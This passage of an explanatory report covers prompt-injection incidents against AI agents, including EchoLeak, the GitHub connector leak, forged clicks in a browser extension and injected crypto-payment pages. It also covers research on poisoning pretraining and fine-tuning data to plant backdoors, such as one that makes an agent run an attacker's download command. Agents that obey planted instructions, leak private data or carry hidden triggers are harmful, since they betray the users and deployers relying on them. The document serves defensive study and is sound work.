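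The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with eight different angles. The 90-degree version separated instructions from data best, scoring 71.4%. A model scores well if it carries out a test instruction that appears among its instructions but not one that appears in the data. The design therefore has an effect, but it is much less reliable than a parameterised query, which works every time. Resisting an attacker who adapts is also harder than ignoring stray instructions in a benchmark.

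*ASIDE* removes the overlap between instructions and data that Pant and colleagues prove exists at the input, but later layers still process the two together. Their theorem exempts only stricter designs. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model, connected by a narrow interface. Another blocks untrusted text from reaching the computations that control actions. A third leaves decisions about tools to software outside the model.

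Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code because both sit in the same memory. Engineers took about three decades to contain these attacks by changing hardware, operating systems and programming languages. The comparison gives some reason for hope, because they managed this even though computers still keep code and data in shared memory.

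Language models may be harder to repair in this way because they have to read untrusted text closely to be useful. The shop's agent can't use reviews to answer a question about a sofa unless the reviews affect what it writes. Software outside the model can stop a review from triggering a refund, but it would not help the recruiter in David C's example, where the harm is the false score itself, which the model can produce without a tool.

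## What injected instructions have done in deployed products

In David C's recruiting example, a person who reads the CV can still catch the false score. An injected instruction can do more damage when the model can act before anyone checks its work. An instruction hidden in a review might make a summariser praise a bad sofa, but it could make the furniture shop's agent misuse its email and refund tools.

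The Google researchers Díaz, Kern and Olive divide the harm into disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", in which an agent does something harmful or against policy. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, quotes their warning that an agent's autonomy and power make it useful but also riskier. Agents that work in many rounds carry more risk because each round can bring in outside text that changes what the agent does next.

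### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text the attacker might have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He chose the name partly because nobody can guess what it means, so he hoped people would look it up, which few had done with "prompt injection".

The shop's agent has the whole trifecta, since it reads order records and product reviews and can send email. Removing its email tool might not prevent a leak. Willison points out that an agent can also pass on stolen information through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks. If the attacker is a customer using the chat, the agent can leak the information in its reply.

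Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, and the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which researchers showed such leaks, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

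A vendor can do this only in its own product. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, which encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. One tool might read private files and another fetch web pages. Each may be safe alone, but neither supplier can see that a user has combined them.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison says. A hidden instruction can trigger a refund if the model reads untrusted text and has a tool that issues refunds. The shop could therefore block the model's access to private data, or its means of sending data out, and still lose money.

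### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security company's research group, found that an outsider could use it to steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

The attacker didn't need an account at the company. The email could stay in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieved the email along with the company's documents. Reports call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to use Copilot.

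Copilot can read whatever the employee can, including email, stored files, internal sites and chat history. The attacker had none of this access and used Copilot's instead. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares this to an ordinary program that gets a more privileged one to open files on its behalf, which is the same problem Hardy described in the compiler.

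The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at that moment, such as earlier chat messages and documents Copilot had just fetched, but not the whole company archive at once. Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, along with filters to keep outside links out of Copilot's answers, but Aim Labs bypassed both.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it, so customers had nothing to install. As far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack before then. Microsoft published an advisory in June. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.

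The only known data thefts using the EchoLeak prompt injection were its discoverers' own tests, so Reddy and Gujral (2025) overstate what happened when they describe it as the first prompt injection known to have stolen real data from a product in everyday use. Willison (2025) describes the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Its main advance was requiring so little from the victim. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could leak only a narrow range of data.

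### The GitHub connector

GitHub is a website where programmers keep software projects in folders called repositories, which can be public or private. Its MCP server is a connector that lets AI agents read and change a user's repositories. In May 2025 the Swiss security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use the server to expose private repositories.

Anyone can report a problem with a public GitHub repository by posting an "issue". The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They played the attacker first, posting an issue containing instructions for an agent. They then took the owner's role and asked Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, to look at the open issues.

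The agent followed the instructions. It had permission to read all the owner's repositories, so it opened the private ones and copied information from them into a proposed change to the game, which anyone could read. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. All three parts of the trifecta came from one connector, which let the agent read the attacker's instructions, read private data and publish that data.

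By default, the program the researchers used asks the user to approve each action. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even people who keep the prompts on may tire of them. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that approval protects users only if they check every detail of every action.

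Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for everyone, but GitHub could not do the same for this attack. Invariant Labs called the problem it found a critical vulnerability in the connector, but explained that the connector's code had no bug. The danger came from giving an agent broad permissions and then letting it read strangers' text. Invariant Labs recommended that users give an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and to one repository per session. It also sells software that enforces such rules.

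GitHub made the attack harder in August 2025, when it began to block passwords and access keys in an agent's requests to public repositories (GitHub, 2025). It warned that other private information could still leak, so this measure would not have protected the salary in the demonstration.

A later option, which GitHub (2025) calls lockdown mode, limits an agent working on a public repository to text from people who have permission to change the code. This would have hidden the researchers' issue from the agent, but it also hides genuine bug reports written by outsiders. DevClass had called a similar earlier proposal "interesting but crude" for that reason.

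Docker's *CVE 2026 48529* describes a flaw in lockdown mode. A server with several users could store the first user's permissions and apply them to everyone else. It could then wrongly treat a stranger's text as safe and show it to an agent. Programmers can fix a bug like this completely because the check runs in ordinary software rather than in the model.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

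Press reports sometimes group ordinary software flaws with prompt injection. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, presents four research findings from July 2026 as examples of one shared flaw. The first concerns Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude work with web pages and online accounts.

Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, Claude would read the data silently.

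The attack triggered a task that Anthropic had built in, and Claude carried it out as designed, so no one had to insert an instruction into the text that Claude reads. The mistake was in the code that decided whether the user had asked for the task. As with EchoLeak, the attacker uses the agent's permissions, but a model that never obeyed outside text would be just as vulnerable here. The deployer has to fix this differently, by verifying that the click came from the user.

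### Criminals' attempts to make agents pay

EchoLeak and the GitHub leak were demonstrations by researchers. Criminals have also tried prompt injection, but their documented attempts are simpler. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the public web. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't normally see.

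The first site imitated the documentation for a piece of programming software. It instructed coding agents to fix an error by sending $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key, which was worthless. Zscaler tested the site on its own agent in an isolated environment, using 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

The trifecta doesn't cover this kind of damage, since the attacker gets money without seeing any private data. The test doesn't show how many real agents would pay. Many have no means of payment, and others have to ask their user first. Mascellino names no victims. The attackers also used the site to try to cheat human programmers, so they could profit even if no agent obeyed.

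The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to rank it as the genuine one. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake site as legitimate when Zscaler gave them nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when it could also see the real site. These mistakes may owe more to ordinary deception than to prompt injection, because a model could believe a false claim about who runs the site without obeying the hidden instruction, just as it might believe a CV with ten invented years of experience.

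### Alibaba Cloud's requests for local data

In a December 2026 case, the injected text came from a supplier, Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing services. Developers can control those services with typed commands, using a tool the company provides. One developer who used the tool through an AI agent found that ordinary requests had begun to return errors containing instructions for the agent.

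According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the agent was asked in the injected text for the computer's login name and internet address, the developer's email address and the location of the project's code. It was also asked for its current task, instructions and available tools. The developer noted that the requests to Alibaba Cloud required none of this information.

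Alibaba Cloud acknowledged sending the prompts. It said that a high rate of requests had triggered a measure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would no longer use prompts for such measures. This explanation may be incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. The developer's earlier heavy use might have flagged the account. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

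Nothing published so far shows that any agent sent the information, so this is an attempted injection with no known loss. It matters to deployers because the text came from a service the developer had chosen, over a connection with a valid security certificate. The certificate confirms who sent the text, but not that an agent can safely follow the instructions in it.

### What Check Point counted

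Individual cases can't show how common prompt injection is. One widely available figure comes from Check Point, a security company that screens the prompts its customers' AI systems receive. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows that detections of longer malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026. By May, such prompts made up almost 1% of those the company observed.

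Check Point counted these prompts by length and did not directly count how many came from web pages, emails or files. It reasons that longer attack texts are more typical of attacks through outside content, and concludes in its report that the pattern "suggests" that indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. On its blog, Check Point calls the rise "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. A headline on its *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* says without qualification that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold.

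The link between length and origin is plausible but weak, because a user can paste a long jailbreak into a chat window and an attacker can put a one-line instruction in an email. Prompts may also have become longer because customers began using agents that read more documents.

A rise in detection counts shows that a company's filters are flagging more text. If the filters and the mix of customers stay the same, a sharp rise is a reason to investigate. The counts don't show whether the model obeyed the text, whether anyone lost anything or whether whoever wrote the text meant harm.

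False alarms can also make up most of the count when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are malicious, and that a detector catches 95% of them but flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It will flag 95 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts, so about 84% of its detections will be wrong. A count near 1% is therefore hard to interpret without the detector's error rate. A count can also be too low, because it leaves out the attacks that the detector misses. For example, Microsoft's classifier would not have counted the EchoLeak email.

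Check Point sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the rise, though that doesn't make its count false. Some of the other incidents in its report involve a different threat. In the report's most prominent case, one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and expose about 400 million records. That attacker was the models' user, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection.

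### What Google found on the web

In April 2026, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for injected instructions. The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The researchers first looked for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek.

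Google found many false alarms, because most of the matching text was educational, such as research papers and articles that quote prompt injections to explain them. Real instructions to AI systems were often harmless too, including pranks, helpful guidance for agents and attempts to keep agents away from a site. Some site owners were trying to improve their search rankings. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists site owners and contributors, as well as attackers, among the people who can embed instructions in a page.

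Google found some malicious instructions, including a small number that tried to make an AI system send out private data. But it saw few advanced attacks and concluded that criminals were not yet making large-scale use of the methods researchers had published in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

Google's results don't necessarily conflict with Check Point's, because Google counted pages and Check Point counted prompts. One malicious page can end up in many prompts if agents visit it often. Google's search also left out social media, where others had already seen prompt injections, and private email, the route EchoLeak used. A search for known patterns can miss new ones, and finding an instruction on a page doesn't show whether any agent has read it.

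## Data poisoning through the text used in pretraining

Data poisoning can change a model's weights if the developer's crawler collects an attacker's page for pretraining, and every product built on the model inherits the change. An instruction hidden in a web page can also mislead an agent that reads the page, but it does not change the weights.

Some poisoning changes a model's behaviour for every user. For example, the model might favour one car maker over another whenever a user compares the two. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or a situation. Someone who tests the model without knowing the trigger will probably see only normal answers.

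### How training links a trigger to a behaviour

Suppose a few hundred pretraining documents contain an unusual string that is always followed by the attacker's chosen behaviour. The model's first predictions after the string are badly wrong, so training changes the weights substantially. Because the string is the best predictor of the text that follows, the model learns, with enough examples, to produce the behaviour whenever the string appears.

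The rest of the training data does little to undo this. Ordinary documents don't contain the string, so they never show anything else following it. For the same reason, the new link hardly affects the model's ordinary answers.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out the effect of a backdoor exactly for a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger to a share π of the examples in one class and gives them the wrong label. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it shifts an example, so a stronger trigger is easier to notice. When π is small, the neuron's accuracy on clean examples changes on the order of π², which is too little to attract attention.

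If the neuron can't learn new features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate follows

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can learn to detect the trigger, the requirement falls to

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

An attacker with a hundredth as much poisoned data would need a trigger ten times as strong in the first case, but only about three times as strong in the second. Learning features makes neural networks useful, but it also makes them easier to backdoor.

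Seddik and Seddik describe their result as consistent with experiments in which a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough for datasets of very different sizes. Their result can explain only part of that finding. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of documents makes up a smaller share of it, so under either formula the attacker would still need a somewhat stronger trigger. The proof also concerns a simple classifier rather than a language model.

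Researchers have also looked inside real language models, using the Gaperon family, whose developers deliberately planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A short Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models detected the phrase early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through their layers. The backdoor then used many of the same components that normally handle the language of a text, rather than a separate mechanism that an inspector could look for.

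The signal can also be hard to detect as it passes through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter model, probes trained to recognise languages still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers. The final layer still processed the hidden signal like an ordinary cue to write French.

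### How outsiders can reach the data

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration of how an outsider could change web-scale datasets.

Carlini and colleagues mainly studied collections of captioned images. Many of these are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original sites. Some site owners let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name can decide what later downloaders receive. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. To find out whether people still downloaded images from such lists, they bought some expired domains, served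 no images from them and monitored the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers replaced only 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a local copy of a dataset of about 400 million images and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the picture they had targeted in 60% of cases.

Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on periodic snapshots of it, not on the live site. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of ten image datasets. The maintainers of six datasets added checks that a downloaded file matches the original. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of earlier expired-domain attacks and found none.

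Language models learn mostly from general crawls of the web, in which Wikipedia is a tiny part. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore asked whether an attacker could use the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that an attempt on a random page would put a comment into the final training data by multiplying three figures:

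0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Of roughly 182,000 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had a comment section. When researchers replaced the comments on saved copies of these pages with their own text, 71.9% of the comments survived the software that extracts plain text. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. Overall, an attacker's comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of pages, which across a whole web crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

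Advertisements also let strangers put text on other people's sites, but they turned out not to work for poisoning pretraining data. An advert loads separately from the page, so its text doesn't appear in the plain text used for training. A deployer therefore can't assume that everything visible on a website will reach a model.

Graf and colleagues never posted to live sites, so the estimate for comments may be too high. Some sites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. The filters came from a single open project, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones.

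### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure the poison in pretraining data as a percentage of the total, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of it, poisoning would become less practical as models grew. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the study behind Anthropic's warning about blog posts. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

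They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. This made 24 combinations. They trained each one three times with different random settings, which produced 72 models.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model, without fine-tuning. They compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low when a text is predictable and high when it is close to random, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

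With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

and its share of the largest model's data was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 20 times their share of the largest model's data, but the backdoor worked in both models. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have required about 155,000 documents of that length.

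The timing supports the idea that the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents. It appeared earlier in training with 500 poisoned documents in the data than with 250, but in both cases most models had seen between 100 and 200 of them when it began to work. This fits the failure of the runs that contained only 100.

Larger models are trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, which could offset the dilution. In the extra runs, halving or doubling the clean text for a model of a given size made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed, which suggests that dilution matters little for this backdoor.

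If the number of poisoned documents needed stays at a few hundred, growth in training data helps the attacker, because the number of pages that a crawler might collect keeps rising. Anthropic argues that the finding is still of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty was always getting any text into the data. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

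The number of poisoned documents probably matters less when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, because clean text then directly counteracts the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained their own models and found that this general damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies did.

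### What the gibberish experiment leaves open

A model that produces gibberish on cue is more a nuisance than a danger. Someone could put the trigger on a website so that assistants produce gibberish when they read it. For the furniture shop, a trigger in a product review could stop the agent from answering questions about that product, but nobody would receive a customer's address or a false refund. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more harmful backdoors, such as ones that bypass a model's safety training.

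Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on text in which between 0.1% and 5% of the examples were poisoned. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success far better than their share of the data did. Poisoning fine-tuning data instead produced the same pattern.

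This backdoor's attack success rate slowly declined, though, when the researchers stopped adding poison and trained the model on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to say why.

Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the model on German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. This was a fairly easy test for the defender, because the training directly opposed the behaviour that the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely. They did not claim to have shown an attack that survives the full training of a real product.

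### A backdoor that survives until an agent is in use

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from the pretraining data to a working agent. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens.

They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. They trained it first on example answers, then with preference training that favoured safe responses, and finally on command-line tasks whose results software could check. An attacker who can only post text on the web could not influence any of these stages.

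The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can replace the program on the server at any time, even long after the agent goes into use. Such a command is far more serious than gibberish because it could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

Hu and colleagues compared a rare trigger with an everyday one. The rare trigger was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page, much as in indirect prompt injection. The everyday trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. People who work with that company's files would type such paths themselves, so the attacker wouldn't need to send the agent anything.

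The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 prompts per trigger, running each prompt 32 times. They counted a run as a success if the agent wrote out the planted command. They then used another model to judge whether the commands in a sample of the successful outputs would have downloaded and run the program. It classified the command as working in 98.5% of the sampled outputs with the everyday trigger and 93.7% of those with the rare one.

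| Size of agent | Everyday trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Everyday trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the everyday trigger, the rate over 32 tries was 24.4% in one run and 83.5% in another. The largest agent's rate with that trigger varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

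Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent meets many prompts and the attacker may need only one success. That is reasonable for an everyday trigger, which could come up throughout the day in a company's work. An attacker who gets one chance to show an agent the rare trigger should expect a success rate closer to 1.8%. If tries succeeded independently at that rate, 32 of them would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts, four times the observed figure. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain prompts, while most prompts never set off the backdoor.

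The attack's success also depended on the design of the poisoned text. The table covers the more effective of two designs. With the other design, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 3.2% of prompts with the everyday trigger, and on almost none with the rare trigger.

The largest agent learned to react to the company's name in any file path, not just the paths in the poisoned text. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts with paths that had never appeared in training and 92.2% of those with paths that had.

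### Clean training and ordinary tests

In these experiments, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to see instead of removing it. The base models rarely produced the planted command, probably because they had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. Training on clean example answers taught them that format, and the rate at which the largest agent produced the command when given the everyday trigger rose from 30.2% to 92.0%. The rate barely changed after preference training (91.3%) and the practice tasks (92.7%).

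Fine-tuning nearly removed Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. This result differs from Hu and colleagues' at least partly because the fine-tuning data was different. Souly and colleagues used examples that directly contradicted the backdoor, while Hu and colleagues used general safety and tool-use examples unrelated to it, which are normally the only kind a model's maker has.

Capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% after pretraining, and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. Once fully trained as agents, the poisoned models chose the right program to run in 67.2% of test tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned one. They never produced the planted command on that test, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on versions of the rare-trigger tasks without the trigger. Models trained without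 poison never produced the command, so chance can't explain the results.

These agents were weak by current standards. The largest reproduced the exact reference command in only 11.5% of the test tasks, and it answered in a single step. An agent that works through many steps could encounter the trigger more often, but it might also check commands before running them.

### Much smaller doses

The main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the data, a large amount that equals about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with smaller amounts, using the rare trigger and the largest model. They had the resources for only one run at each level.

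| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The fall from 20.0% to 1.4% is probably a little exaggerated, because the run at 0.1% was the most successful of the three in the main experiment. The agent also did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. But the agent still produced the planted command for about 14 of the 1,000 prompts with the trigger, and for none of the same tasks without it.

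All five of Hu and colleagues' runs with 250 documents, the number that had been enough to cause gibberish, ended with a 0.0% success rate. Four used the two smaller models, and the fifth used the largest model with the everyday trigger. They didn't test that trigger on the largest model at any dose between 250 documents and the full 0.1%, so nobody knows how much poison its 92.7% success rate requires.

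### Whether the two studies agree

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that reliably produced gibberish at every model size. The same number was not enough for Hu and colleagues, whose documents were about one-eighth as long. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contain roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used, but the backdoor they planted worked on 1.4% of prompts.

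The most likely reason is that one behaviour is harder to learn than the other. Producing gibberish takes no precision, but the agent has to reproduce an exact command in a format it first saw after pretraining, and still do so after three more stages of training. Work on fine-tuning is consistent with this. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden tool call in a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 succeeded. The number needed may therefore stay constant as clean data grows, but be much higher for some behaviours than for others.

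Hu and colleagues' main experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for the backdoor, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison. Their smaller runs did vary the amount of clean text, but the results showed no clear pattern. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The largest model had seen more than twice as much clean text as the middle one, so dilution could explain its low score. Chance could also explain it, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs in the main experiment differed so much.

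### What this means for the largest models

The largest poisoned model in these two studies had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues describe leading models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. If the number of poisoned tokens needed stays constant as datasets grow, the same 420,000 tokens would be enough for a simple backdoor in a hypothetical dataset of 10 trillion tokens. If the share needed stays constant at 0.1%, an attacker would need 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million short documents. A patient attacker might manage 420,000 tokens, but 10 billion would take a huge operation that the model's maker would have many chances to notice.

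Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their main experiments and showed no sign of levelling off, but this is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. They trained models to prefer one company over another, without any trigger, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the planted bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

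The trigger may explain the difference. Ordinary conversations include many questions and opinions, which can correct a general bias, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Both trends come from small models, so they may not hold for the largest ones. Many developers now add a stage near the end of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage would affect a backdoor.

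Both backdoor studies put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get them past a crawler and a model maker's filters. At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 web pages to place 250 documents, which they consider possible with automated commenting. Placing the 500,000 documents used in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would mean targeting several hundred million pages. Some makers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that causes gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions survived.

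## Poisoned fine-tuning data and tampered model files

To poison pretraining data, an attacker has to get text collected by a crawler and past the model maker's filters. There may be fewer obstacles when the furniture shop adapts a model. The shop might fine-tune on its customers' chats, examples written by contractors, a public dataset or another model's answers. If it runs an open-weight model, it also downloads files that a stranger may have altered.

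### How many poisoned examples fine-tuning needs

Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in pretraining with 250 documents, also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The training data combined harmless questions and answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers. With a backdoor like this, anyone who knows the trigger can jailbreak the model by adding it to a request.

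The researchers varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They summarised the Llama results in a formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned share of the data falls from 3% to 0.034%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so the slow growth in the number of examples needed is more reliable than the exact figures.

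They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service. A backdoor that made the model answer in German exceeded an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it had on Llama. The researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its service.

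One possible reason is the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered this setting from 16 to 1 in the German test, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A shop can therefore make poisoning harder by lowering the learning rate, though its genuine examples will also have less effect.

The order of the examples matters too. When the researchers put all the poison at the start and followed it with 100,000 harmless examples, the Llama backdoor almost disappeared. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, unless the learning rate fell steadily during training. A shop that keeps training the same model on each new month of chats should worry about poison at the end, because the newest data always comes last.

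Ordinary testing would probably miss such a backdoor. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, one Llama model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase.

In these laboratory tests, the researchers wrote both the requests and the answers. A contractor or a dataset's publisher could do the same, but a customer of the furniture shop writes only one side of each chat. To teach the model a bad answer, the customer would first have to get that answer from the agent or a member of staff. More complicated behaviours, such as the hidden tool call in the *SilentCall* tests, may also need more examples.

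### What clean preference training does to the backdoor

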